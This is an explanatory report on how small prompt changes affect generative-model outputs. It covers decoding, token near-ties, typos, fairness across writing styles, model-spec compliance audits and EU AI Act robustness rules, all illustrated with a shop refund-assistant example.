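# Controllability of generative models: how much small changes in a prompt change the output, and how to measure and reduce it

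## What it means to control a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. The prompt is that request plus everything else the model receives before it produces anything. Controllability is the extent to which people can get a model to behave as they ask, from any reasonable starting point and in any reasonable wording. Models often fall short because two prompts that mean the same thing can lead to different answers. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a review of OpenAI's family of language models, lists sensitivity to the prompt among the limitations that have persisted through every generation.

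Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers and refunds any purchase within 30 days. A customer who bought headphones 20 days ago asks whether she can return them. The right answer is yes, however she phrases the question.

### From prompt to text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science. For Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

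The model turns the prompt into a sequence of tokens and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate rule then picks one. The program adds that token to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until the model produces an end token or the reply reaches a maximum length. No step fixes the whole answer in advance, though many recent models first produce a stretch of reasoning by the same loop.

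Decoding is the rule that picks the token. Suppose the shop's assistant is about to begin its reply, and the probabilities are 60% for "Yes", 30% for "No" and 10% for "That". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Yes". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so about three replies in ten would start with "No".

Temperature adjusts how random the draw is. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 they become roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, which is greedy decoding again.

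An early draw matters more than a late one, because the model uses each token to calculate the ones that follow. A reply that opens with "No" will probably go on to explain a refusal. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if each draw had a 3% chance of producing an implausible token, a 500-token reply would almost certainly contain at least one. Lowering the temperature makes such tokens rarer but doesn't rule them out, so many systems also exclude the least likely tokens, either by keeping only the k most probable ones (top-k) or by keeping the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen share (top-p).

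Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers, and some models no longer allow it. Greedy decoding, which this setting selects, is deterministic in theory, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs at temperature 0, both on its own service and on those of other cloud providers. Anthropic's documentation for its programming tools marks temperature as deprecated for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. The programming site Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 on those models, while some other vendors' reasoning models also refuse non-default values. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on October 7, 2026. An operator who uses these models has to accept some randomness and measure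 it.

In a chat product, the user's message is only part of the prompt. The developer or operator puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before it. The shop's system prompt might contain the refund policy, the tone to adopt and the subjects to avoid. Customers normally never see it. Barolo notes that ChatGPT also adds a fixed system prompt to the underlying model. The model receives the shop's instructions, the earlier conversation and the customer's question as one sequence of tokens, and any of them can affect the output.

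Most text-to-image models start from random noise and refine the whole image over a series of steps, rather than building it piece by piece. The prompt steers each step towards an image that fits the description. A number called the seed fixes the initial noise. Changing the seed changes the picture even when the prompt stays the same, so a fair comparison of two prompts has to take the seed into account.

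### Ways to control a model

There are broadly four things an operator can do to get the behaviour it wants:

- Prompting: write instructions in the system prompt or the message, and leave the model as it is.
- Examples: put a few sample questions with good answers into the prompt, a practice known as few-shot prompting.
- Training: change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by training it further on chosen texts or on people's preferences between answers.
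- Acting on internal activations: alter the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it runs, so as to push the output towards, say, a more formal style.

The shop can do the first two in an afternoon. Training requires data and either access to the weights or a vendor that offers training. Changing activations requires access to the model's internals, and companies that sell a model over the internet do not usually provide it.

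All four approaches assume that the model can produce the desired behaviour. In *GenCtrl*, a study from Apple, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) object that developers rarely check this. They use concepts from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and other systems, to ask separately whether some input can produce the desired output from a given starting prompt, whether this holds for all or nearly all starting prompts, and whether the output matches the value the user requested. Their formal definition of controllability concerns the range of outputs that can be reached from every starting prompt. It does not cover whether the output matches the request, which this report calls faithfulness to the request.

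One of the researchers' experiments shows the difference between being able to produce an output and producing it when asked. They asked small language models for stories at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and after each attempt told the models how far off they were. With five examples in the prompt and five rounds of conversation, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could both cover the entire range from nearly all of the starting prompts, but Qwen3-4B came closer to the level requested. An operator might still get the right formality from Gemma3-4B, but perhaps only by asking for a different number from the one it wants. Similarly, if the shop asks for 50 words and receives 90, but gets 50 by asking for 20, the assistant can produce the right length but is still unfaithful to the request.

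A model can also be easy to control in some respects and hard to control in others. Gemma3-4B did very well when Cheng and colleagues asked for an even or odd number or for a text of a given length, but poorly on formality. Control also depends on how specific the request is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested methods of steering language, sentiment and personality at three levels: what to express, how to express it, and the concrete form it takes in the text. Control often got worse at the finer levels. A shop that can make its assistant friendly may therefore be unable to make it apologise exactly once, in the opening sentence.

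### Controllable, accurate, consistent

Accuracy is how often the answer is right. Consistency is how often the model gives the same result, in the respect that matters, when the result ought to be the same. For the shop, the refund decision matters, but it is fine if one reply is chattier than another. Three imaginary assistants, all with the 30-day policy in their system prompts, show how accuracy and consistency can differ. The first three messages in the table are equivalent prompts, meaning prompts that differ in wording or format but call for the same output. The last message changes a fact.

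| Customer's message | Right answer | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I get a refund on headphones I bought 20 days ago?" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I bought headphones 20 days ago and I'd like my money back." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "headphones bought 20 days ago, refund??" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Can I get a refund on headphones I bought 40 days ago?" | No | No | No | Yes |

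Assistant A gives the same answer to all three wordings, and it is wrong each time. B is usually right, but a customer who types in a hurry loses her money. C answers every wording of the 20-day question correctly, but its answer does not depend on the date, so it also promises a refund that the policy rules out. B and C both score three out of four on accuracy, so that score alone would not show a shop that B needs to be steadier across wordings and C more responsive to the date. A shop that tested only the three equivalent prompts would give A and C full marks for consistency.

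Real accuracy figures can hide much of what is wrong with B. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama-2-70B-chat, a model Meta released in 2023, scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 45 percentage points more with its best. The model is old and the two prompts are extremes, but anyone who had run only one of them would have been confident in a misleading number.

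Suppose the shop cuts its refund period to 14 days and updates the system prompt. All four answers should become no. Assistant C still says yes, so the shop has no control over it in this respect. Assistant A says no every time and appears to follow the instruction, but it also said no under the old policy. The shop has to test both policies to find out that the instruction makes no difference to A. Consistency therefore cannot establish controllability, because a program that gives the same reply to every prompt is perfectly consistent but ignores its instructions.

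Controllability does not guarantee accuracy either. If an employee enters the refund limit in the assistant's instructions as 300 days instead of 30, and the assistant then offers a refund on headphones bought nine months ago, it is following its instructions exactly. The customer gets a wrong answer about the shop's policy because of the employee's mistake.

Prompt sensitivity is the closest of these notions to consistency, and people often use the two as opposites. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines it as how strongly the output depends on the exact wording of the prompt, and studies it in next-token probabilities. A model can be sensitive in this sense and still give consistent answers. If a rewording lowers the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 55%, greedy decoding still gives "Yes", so the customer sees no difference even though the answer is now much closer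 to changing.

The aim is therefore to make the model insensitive only to prompt changes that should not affect the answer. The shop wants the answer to change when the purchase date or the policy changes, but not when only the phrasing does. A remedy that made the model less sensitive to every change would turn B into C.

### Four sources of variation

When the shop gets two different answers to what looks like the same question, the cause could be in any of four places, and each needs a different test.

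The simplest case is running the same prompt twice. Any difference between the outputs is repeat-run noise, because the prompt hasn't changed. This noise is expected with sampling and can persist at temperature zero. In image generation, a new seed also produces it.

Another possible cause is a switch to an equivalent prompt, as when a customer drops the capital letters or asks for her money back instead of a refund. Before the shop can blame the wording, it must know how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. Suppose the assistant says yes 80% of the time to each of two wordings, so the wording has no effect. If the shop runs each wording once, the two answers will still differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Many anecdotes about a phrase that fixed a chatbot may reflect only this random variation.

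Variation can also come from a detail that should not matter, such as the customer mentioning that it is raining or signing with a different name. This is more than a rewording because the message now contains different information, and somebody has to decide that the information is irrelevant. That is easy for a customer's name. It is harder if she adds that the headphones were a present, since a shop could reasonably have a separate rule for gifts. The shop has to settle its rule before an answer that changes with the detail can count as a defect.

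Finally, the model or the system prompt may change while the customer's message stays the same. A line added to the system prompt to make the assistant warmer could also make it more generous with refunds. Model changes are harder to avoid because vendors withdraw old versions. Anthropic, for example, has scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, 2026, and recommends moving to Claude Sonnet 5.5. A replacement may even split the same message into different tokens, as Claude Haiku 5.5 does compared with Claude Haiku 4.5.

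With some products, the operator may not know which model answered. OpenAI presents GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each request. Afridi and colleagues conclude that "the model" and "the deployed system" are no longer easy to separate. A shop that tests its assistant is testing the combination of model, router, system prompt and settings running that day, and the results may no longer apply when any of these changes.

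## Why a small change in a prompt can change the output a lot

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. To turn these scores into next-token probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and rescales the results to add up to one. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, since adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged. Rewording the prompt usually shifts the scores at least a little, and the effect on the answer depends on how close the top tokens' scores were.

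### Near ties

Suppose the shop's assistant is about to begin its reply, and only "Yes" and "No" are likely first words. The customer asks for a "refund" in one version of her message and for her "money back" in another. The second wording raises the score of "No" by 0.2.

| Situation | Score of "Yes" | Score of "No" | Probability of "Yes" | Greedy decoding picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie, "refund" | 2.0 | 1.9 | 52.5% | Yes |
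| Near tie, "money back" | 2.0 | 2.1 | 47.5% | No |
| Clear lead, "refund" | 5.0 | 1.9 | 95.7% | Yes |
| Clear lead, "money back" | 5.0 | 2.1 | 94.8% | Yes |

In the near tie, greedy decoding gives a yes to everyone who writes "refund" and a no to everyone who writes "money back". With sampling at temperature 1, the same change in wording lowers the share of customers who get a yes by only five points. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the random variation, but it can make the effect of wording larger.

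Under greedy decoding, a rewording changes the chosen token only if it shifts the difference between the top two scores by more than the gap between them, or if a third token overtakes both. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about training language models, puts this gap at typically 1 to 3 points in mathematics and code. It hypothesizes that the gap explains why two different ways of compressing a model each changed roughly 40% of its tokens. The same arithmetic applies to rewording. Rounding differences in the computing hardware can also change which token wins a near tie, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, which is one reason repeated runs of the same prompt can differ at temperature zero.

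In many cases, one answer is much more probable than the others. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of a model that answers questions about medical images, reports that only 0.16% of the paraphrase pairs in a standard test set led to opposite yes/no answers. The researchers had to collect more such pairs separately to have enough to study.

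### How one token changes the rest

Because each token feeds into the calculation of the next, a switch at one position changes the scores at every later one.

Suppose two equivalent prompts have a 1% chance of producing different tokens at each position, as long as the replies have been identical up to that point. The chance that the replies diverge within the first 100 tokens is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and within 500 tokens it is over 99%. In practice the risk is much higher at positions where two tokens are almost equally likely, but long replies will rarely match word for word.

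Many of these divergences are harmless. "You can return them" and "You may return them" give the same decision. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) measured how often a divergence changes the reasoning or the final answer. The researchers gave Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, school mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset and blocked its access to a single word of the prompt throughout its reply. In 54.7% of cases, the first token to differ was an ordinary word rather than a number, a logical term or a name. Even so, 29.4% of the replies contained substantively different reasoning, according to another language model that compared them, and 23.0% reached a different final answer.

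In this test, 13.5% of the replies went from wrong to right and 4.6% went from right to wrong. These figures don't give a rate for ordinary rewordings. The researchers counted only questions for which they had found a suitable word to suppress, and suppressing a word throughout a reply is a harsher intervention than replacing it with a synonym.

### From wording to scores

Liu and Chu use calculus to study why rewording a prompt can change the scores so much. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then transforms. The model calculates the next token from the list at the last position in the prompt. Here, h₀ is this internal representation for one prompt, h₁ is the representation for an equivalent prompt, and Δh is the difference h₁ − h₀.

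A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a curved function near a point by a straight line. Applied here, it gives

log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · Δh

where p is the probability of a chosen token, normally the correct answer, and g is the gradient, which records how quickly log p changes as each number in h₀ changes. The dot means that one multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can never be larger than the product of the lists' lengths (in the geometric sense), so

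|change in log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

In a hypothetical example, if the gradient has length 0.05 and the representations are a distance of 2 apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.1, so the probability could rise by about 10%. With a distance of 40, the limit is 2, and the probability could rise more than sevenfold. If a model's internal representations of equivalent prompts were close together, its output probabilities for them could therefore differ only a little.

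Liu and Chu found the opposite. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests into 12 templates, which are fixed wordings and layouts that can hold different questions, and ran the resulting prompts through 11 models. In Llama3.2-3B, on a test of science questions, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank across the same layers, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. They contrast this with an image classifier, ResNet-101, which moved pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its stages.

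The contrast is weaker than it looks because Liu and Chu scaled the image representations to length one before measuring them, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without this scaling. Some of the growth may also come from the longer lists at later layers.

A high bound also allows a large change in output without proving that one will occur, because the predicted change is zero if Δh is at right angles to the gradient, however large the distance. A small distance does not guarantee the same output either. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) found that final-layer representations in GPT-2-Small could look alike and still lead to different predictions. Liu and Chu acknowledge that their linear approximation may introduce errors. It is least reliable where their distances are largest,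 because a straight line fits a curve best over short distances.

They also report that, within each family of models, those with a higher average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. This is a correlation, and each family contained only two or three models.

### Forcing the distance to zero

Better evidence comes from activation patching, an experiment that changes the representations directly. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the technique with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher records the model's internal numbers at one layer and position while the model processes the first prompt, then inserts them at the same layer while it processes the second. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, those numbers were enough to cause the change.

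Liu and Chu took pairs of equivalent prompts and, at a chosen layer, overwrote the representation of one prompt with that of the other. This set the distance between the two representations to zero at that layer. They let the remaining layers run as usual and compared the result with the other prompt's normal output. For Qwen1.5-4B on the science questions, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the intervention, roughly a twelvefold difference in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at the halfway point, and 0.73, about a twofold difference, at three quarters. The intervention reduced sensitivity in all 11 models and on all four multiple-choice tests.

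This shows causally that wording affects the output through differences in the internal representation. It is less clear that the distance itself matters, because overwriting a representation also transfers whatever information it holds, and a later intervention leaves fewer layers in which the original wording can have an effect. The method would not help the shop much, because it makes the answer to one wording resemble the answer to another, whether or not that other answer is right.

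### Template against question

Liu and Chu also compared how much the template and the question each contributed to variation in the next token's raw score. The template contributed more in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. This would mean that the fixed text an operator puts around a question can change the scores more than the question does.

Their templates were not fully equivalent, though. Some ended with "Answer:", some stopped after the last option, and some told the model to reply with A, B, C or D. A letter is much more likely to come next after "Answer:" than after a list of options, so part of the difference may come from how each template ends. A template could also raise the scores of all four letters together, which would count as a large effect here without changing which letter scores highest.

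All of these results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, including several from the 2019 GPT-2 family. The tests were multiple-choice, except for one set of open-ended instructions, and the analysis covers only the next token rather than a whole reply. It is an open question whether equivalent prompts diverge in the same way in the much larger models that companies now sell.

### Typos and broken tokens

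In most of Liu and Chu's tests, typing errors moved the representations furthest, followed by slips in spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then by paraphrases. They attribute this to tokenization, since a typo can break up a token while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact.

A common word such as "problem" may be a single token, but if a customer types "porblem", the program may have to split it into several unfamiliar fragments. When a model processes a token, it draws on other tokens in different proportions, through a mechanism called attention. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the fragments took up a disproportionate share of attention, an effect it calls attention diversion.

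In one study, researchers altered one word in ten in 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning tests, and tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5% of the original GSM8K problems, but 70.6% with typos from hitting a neighbouring key and 56.9% with adjacent characters swapped. Adding fillers such as "um" barely lowered the score, to 84.0%.

The results with fillers suggest that length isn't the cause. Zhu and colleagues tried to confirm this by padding clean prompts to the same number of tokens as the misspelt ones. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swapped characters. These two-point differences from padding are small for a test of that size and go in opposite directions, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

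A second intervention gives stronger causal evidence. For each model, the researchers took 100 GSM8K problems with swapped characters in the prompts and restored the correct token content, the attention pattern from the clean prompt, or both.

- Restoring attention alone lowered accuracy further, significantly so in three of the four models. A model that attends to the right place still finds the wrong token there.
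- Restoring the content alone clearly helped only one model.
- Restoring both recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. The fourth had lost too little accuracy to give a stable estimate.

Broken tokens therefore seem to do their damage through content and attention together, at least on this test and with this kind of error.

How much attention typos divert does not predict how much they reduce accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, typos diverted less attention in GSM8K than in a yes/no reading test, but reduced accuracy several times as much. The location of the typos matters more. When Zhu and colleagues put typos only in the text that a model needed to solve a problem, accuracy fell by 21 points. When the typos were in irrelevant sentences, it fell by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

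Character swaps did the most damage when they hit numbers. Among GSM8K problems that a model had solved in their clean form, 77% went wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it hit only other text. Some of these errors occurred because the swap changed the question, which isn't prompt sensitivity. Swapping the digits of 21 gives 12, and a model that calculates with 12 has answered the question it received. Under the shop's 14-day policy, a customer who types "12 days ago" instead of "21" should get a different answer.

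Zhu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 100 examples from each of the four tests. Wrong keys lowered its average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning turned off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes the loss larger, but the evidence is weak. On 100 examples, a score of around 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and in one of the four tests reasoning halved the loss. They also had no access to the model's internals, so they couldn't check whether diverted attention was responsible.

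### Grouping by wording

The distance between two equivalent prompts is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart prompts with different content are. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) compares the two distances in models with 78 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The models played a text game about household tasks, and the researchers described each situation in four formats, ranging from tagged fields to ordinary prose.

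Prompts in the same format had much more similar representations than prompts describing the same situation in different formats. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was above 0.99 for different situations in the same format, but only 0.38 to 0.55 for the same situation in different formats.

This finding is a correlation. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) notes that a change in a model's representations does not by itself show that they cause a change in behaviour. When Aissi and colleagues trained the models on all four formats, success rates became more even across those formats, but the representations stayed just as far apart. Representations can therefore group by wording even when behaviour is fairly consistent, although training that brings the representations together also made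 performance steadier.

### Wording as a clue to the task

*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) treats a rewording as information, rather than as a disturbance like the explanations so far. In this account, a prompt suggests how to interpret the input, which parts of it are important and what kind of problem it poses. Two wordings can therefore lead to different answers by suggesting different tasks.

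In one experiment, three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The pairs stayed the same while the instructions emphasised different relations. When the instructions stressed contradiction, Qwen3-4B identified 97.0% of the real contradictions, up from 80.7%. When they stressed uncertainty, it identified more of the pairs with neither relation, but its overall accuracy fell from 85.8% to 75.4%. In another experiment, presenting a question as a comparison or as a chain of linked facts had weaker and less regular effects.

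Only the instructions changed, so they caused the shifts. The researchers looked only at outputs, so the claim that the models inferred a different task is an interpretation. The instructions were also meant to differ, so the prompts were not equivalent. It is plausible that a rewording that keeps the meaning works in the same way, but this is conjecture. For example, "I'd like my money back" may resemble the complaints in a model's training text, while "Can I get a refund?" may resemble questions about policy.

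The order in which a question names two items can change a model's answer. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, naming the rivers in both orders. They separately asked for the underlying figures, such as each river's length. The models often gave answers that contradicted their own figures, and order of mention was the strongest of the three surface cues they examined. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position that the model tended to choose. The effect of order is causal, because the researchers reversed it while keeping the rest of the question fixed. Something they did not measure might explain the apparent effects of the other cues, such as how famous each item is.

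The largest models, with about 32 billion parameters, relied more on their own figures, and step-by-step reasoning increased this reliance in models of every size. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently help when the prompt contained typos. This may be because reasoning can help a model recall a river's length but cannot restore a number that a typo has removed from the question.

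## Deciding which behaviour must stay constant

An operator has to decide which differences in the output would matter, since it cannot expect every rewording to leave the output unchanged. The choice depends on why the operator wants constant behaviour. The operator has to write these differences down before testing, because it is easy to excuse a difference after seeing it.

### Customers with the same need

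Two customers who bought the same headphones on the same day should get the same refund decision, even if one writes better English. People have writing habits, so a model that handles some habits badly will repeatedly make mistakes with the same customers. If everyone varied their wording at random, the mistakes would be spread evenly across customers.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) looked for this effect in writing tasks in *Lost in Translation*. They took Chinese prompts that real people had sent to chatbots, used a language model to translate each into English at several levels of fluency, and ran 5,000 of the translations through 34 open-weight models. Another language model graded the prompts from 1 to 4 on qualities such as spelling, vocabulary and development of ideas. One extra point on one of these qualities went with a response rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale.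 A tenfold increase in model size went with a rating about 0.21 points higher.

The effects are small, although a customer who writes poorly in several respects may get a slightly worse response for each. They are also uncertain, because a language model scored the responses and its scores correlated at only 0.55 with those of two human annotators. Part of the gap in response quality may also be legitimate, since a prompt with less developed ideas gives the model less to work with. Among prompts with closely matched meanings, better spelling and vocabulary still helped, but better grammar went with slightly worse responses.

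Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, report larger gaps between demographic groups. They had Llama-2-13B rewrite questions about people's incomes as if a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman were asking. A second model then predicted whether each income exceeded $50,000. It was right 60% of the time for the Black women's versions, 70% for both white groups and 75% for the Black men's.

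We can learn very little about real users from these figures, because a model imitated all four groups. The researchers' printed example for a Black woman is a crude caricature. It also turns into a refusal halfway through and leaves out the age, occupation and other facts needed for the prediction. The second model got that case wrong, but the missing facts may fully explain the error, without any effect from phrasing.

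*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) found almost no difference between groups in a test that varied the user's race and kept the prompts the same. Across 100,000 prompts, the quality of GPT-4o-mini's responses differed by at most 0.15%, which was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the findings of Zhou and colleagues, who varied how people wrote rather than who they were. A shop needs to test both separately, changing only the customer's name in one test and only the wording in the other.

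### Tests that carry over

The shop might test its assistant on a few hundred messages before launch. Customers will then write thousands of others, and the test results are only useful if the assistant's behaviour carries over to those new messages.

Whether a change to a model appears to make it more biased can depend on how the prompt is worded. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) examined quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. It tested 50 combinations of model and quantization method on the same question-answering task, using five wordings for each. The share of biased answers moved in the same direction under all five wordings in only 14 of the 50. If the directions were random, about three would agree by chance (50 × 2 × 0.5⁵), so quantization seems to have a real effect. But two testers who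 each used one wording could easily have reached opposite conclusions about whether it made a model more biased.

The count doesn't measure the size of each change, so some reversals may be trivial. The size also varied a lot with the wording. Compressing SmolLM2 1.7B, a small model, reduced biased answers by 3 percentage points under one wording and 32 under another.

### Software that reads the output

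If the assistant passes its decision to a program that pays the refund, the format has to be exactly the same every time. A person understands "Refund approved" and "You'll get your money back" as the same decision, but the program may look for the word "yes" after the label "decision" and find nothing if the label has changed.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example of this failure. The prompt described a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and wheezing. It asked for a diagnosis in JSON, a text format that pairs labels with values, using the labels "answer" and "explanation". After some words in the prompt changed, the model still correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but it used the labels "My answer is" and "In this status". After a change in sentence structure, it got both the labels and the diagnosis wrong.

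Alkaeed's study covered GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to medicine. For each type of change, Alkaeed drew 100 questions from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions.

| Range across the five models | Original prompt | Words replaced | Sentences restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid responses | 98.1–99.4% | 95.7–96.3% | 93.2–94.8% |
| Valid responses that followed the instructions | 97.5–99.3% | 94.9–96.7% | 90.1–95.3% |

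Every model got worse, but a fall of five points is close to the margin of error on 100 questions. The first row is also unclear, because Alkaeed defines it as the share of valid responses without saying whether a valid response must be correct. In the worked example, though, a wrong diagnosis counts as a failure. The table has no figures for incorrect dosages or missed critical findings, although Alkaeed warns of both in the abstract. Some replacements, such as "stethoscope" for "auscultation" (listening to the body), may also have changed the meaning. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often rewording changes a diagnosis, particularly in current models. The lung example is still useful to anyone writing requirements, because the format failed while the decision was right. The shop should have separate requirements for the format and the decision.

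### Published rules of conduct

Some developers publish a specification of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes one that covers how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and behave safely. A specification makes a general claim about a model's behaviour, so the claim is wrong if the model follows a rule when asked politely but breaks it when asked bluntly, even if the developer's tests all used polite prompts.

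Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that the public is likely to benefit from model specifications only if it has evidence that models follow them. Without that evidence, people might trust a model that doesn't follow its specification or avoid one that does.

The evidence so far shows substantial gaps between developers' rules and their models' behaviour. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts for each rule in documents from three developers, and chose 20 per rule. Each developer's own models then answered the prompts and judged the answers. Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The comparison is unfair to Google, because its document was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research system from 2022. Chan doubts that those rules still apply to Google's models.

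OpenAI has since published its own measurements in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. The evaluation used 596 prompts for 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause, which is hardly enough to test whether a model keeps to a clause when the wording changes. Ahmed and colleagues used more prompts per rule, but wrote them to explore different situations rather than rewordings of a single request.

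An operator writing its own rules can learn more from the failures in these audits than from their scores. One clause in OpenAI's specification told models to prevent imminent harm but to offer only generic advice. The judges in *SpecEval* marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, even though a person whose heart has stopped needs it. The shop could make the same mistake by writing "never discuss refunds after 30 days", because an assistant that politely explained why a customer was too late would fail.

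Rules can also contradict each other. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models' responses differed widely, and the researchers found direct conflicts between the principles involved. Three models that judged compliance agreed only moderately. The shop can catch some of these problems by asking two employees to judge the same 20 replies against the draft rules. If they disagree about a reply, the rule probably needs rewriting.

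A developer's specification cannot replace this work, since it leaves out details specific to a business. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, does not contain the shop's refund period. Chan suggests that specifications from the companies that deploy models could be more useful than those from developers, who serve a wide range of users and are unlikely to set rules for each domain.

### What European law requires

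*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people.

That last requirement could plausibly cover a system whose decisions depend on how people phrase their requests. But the article does not mention rewording and sets no minimum score. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

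The Act places the duty on providers, the companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name. They must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, ties the required performance to the system's intended purpose and urges providers to explain that performance clearly to deployers. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so an ordinary refund assistant would probably fall outside it.

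### When a different answer is right

The shop has a written policy that determines which facts should affect a refund. Many deployments have nothing as clear, so their operators may not know whether a change in the output is a fault.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, studied a difficult case. A US survey asked households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers. Among households where the same person replied both times, 41% gave a different answer in 2009. For each of 800 households from the survey, the researchers gave seven models the household's age, education, income and wealth in 2007, with either its 2007 or its 2009 answer about risk. The models recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks.

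| Model | Average change in stock share, all 800 households | Average change where the risk answer changed | Same prompt twice, 200 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 points | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

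Results varied little between repeated runs, so nearly all of the movement came from the risk answer. Three rewritten versions of the prompt, tested on 100 households, changed the average movement by at most 2.5 points. This test measures how strongly the models reacted to the risk answer on average, so it does not show whether a given client would receive the same advice under each wording.

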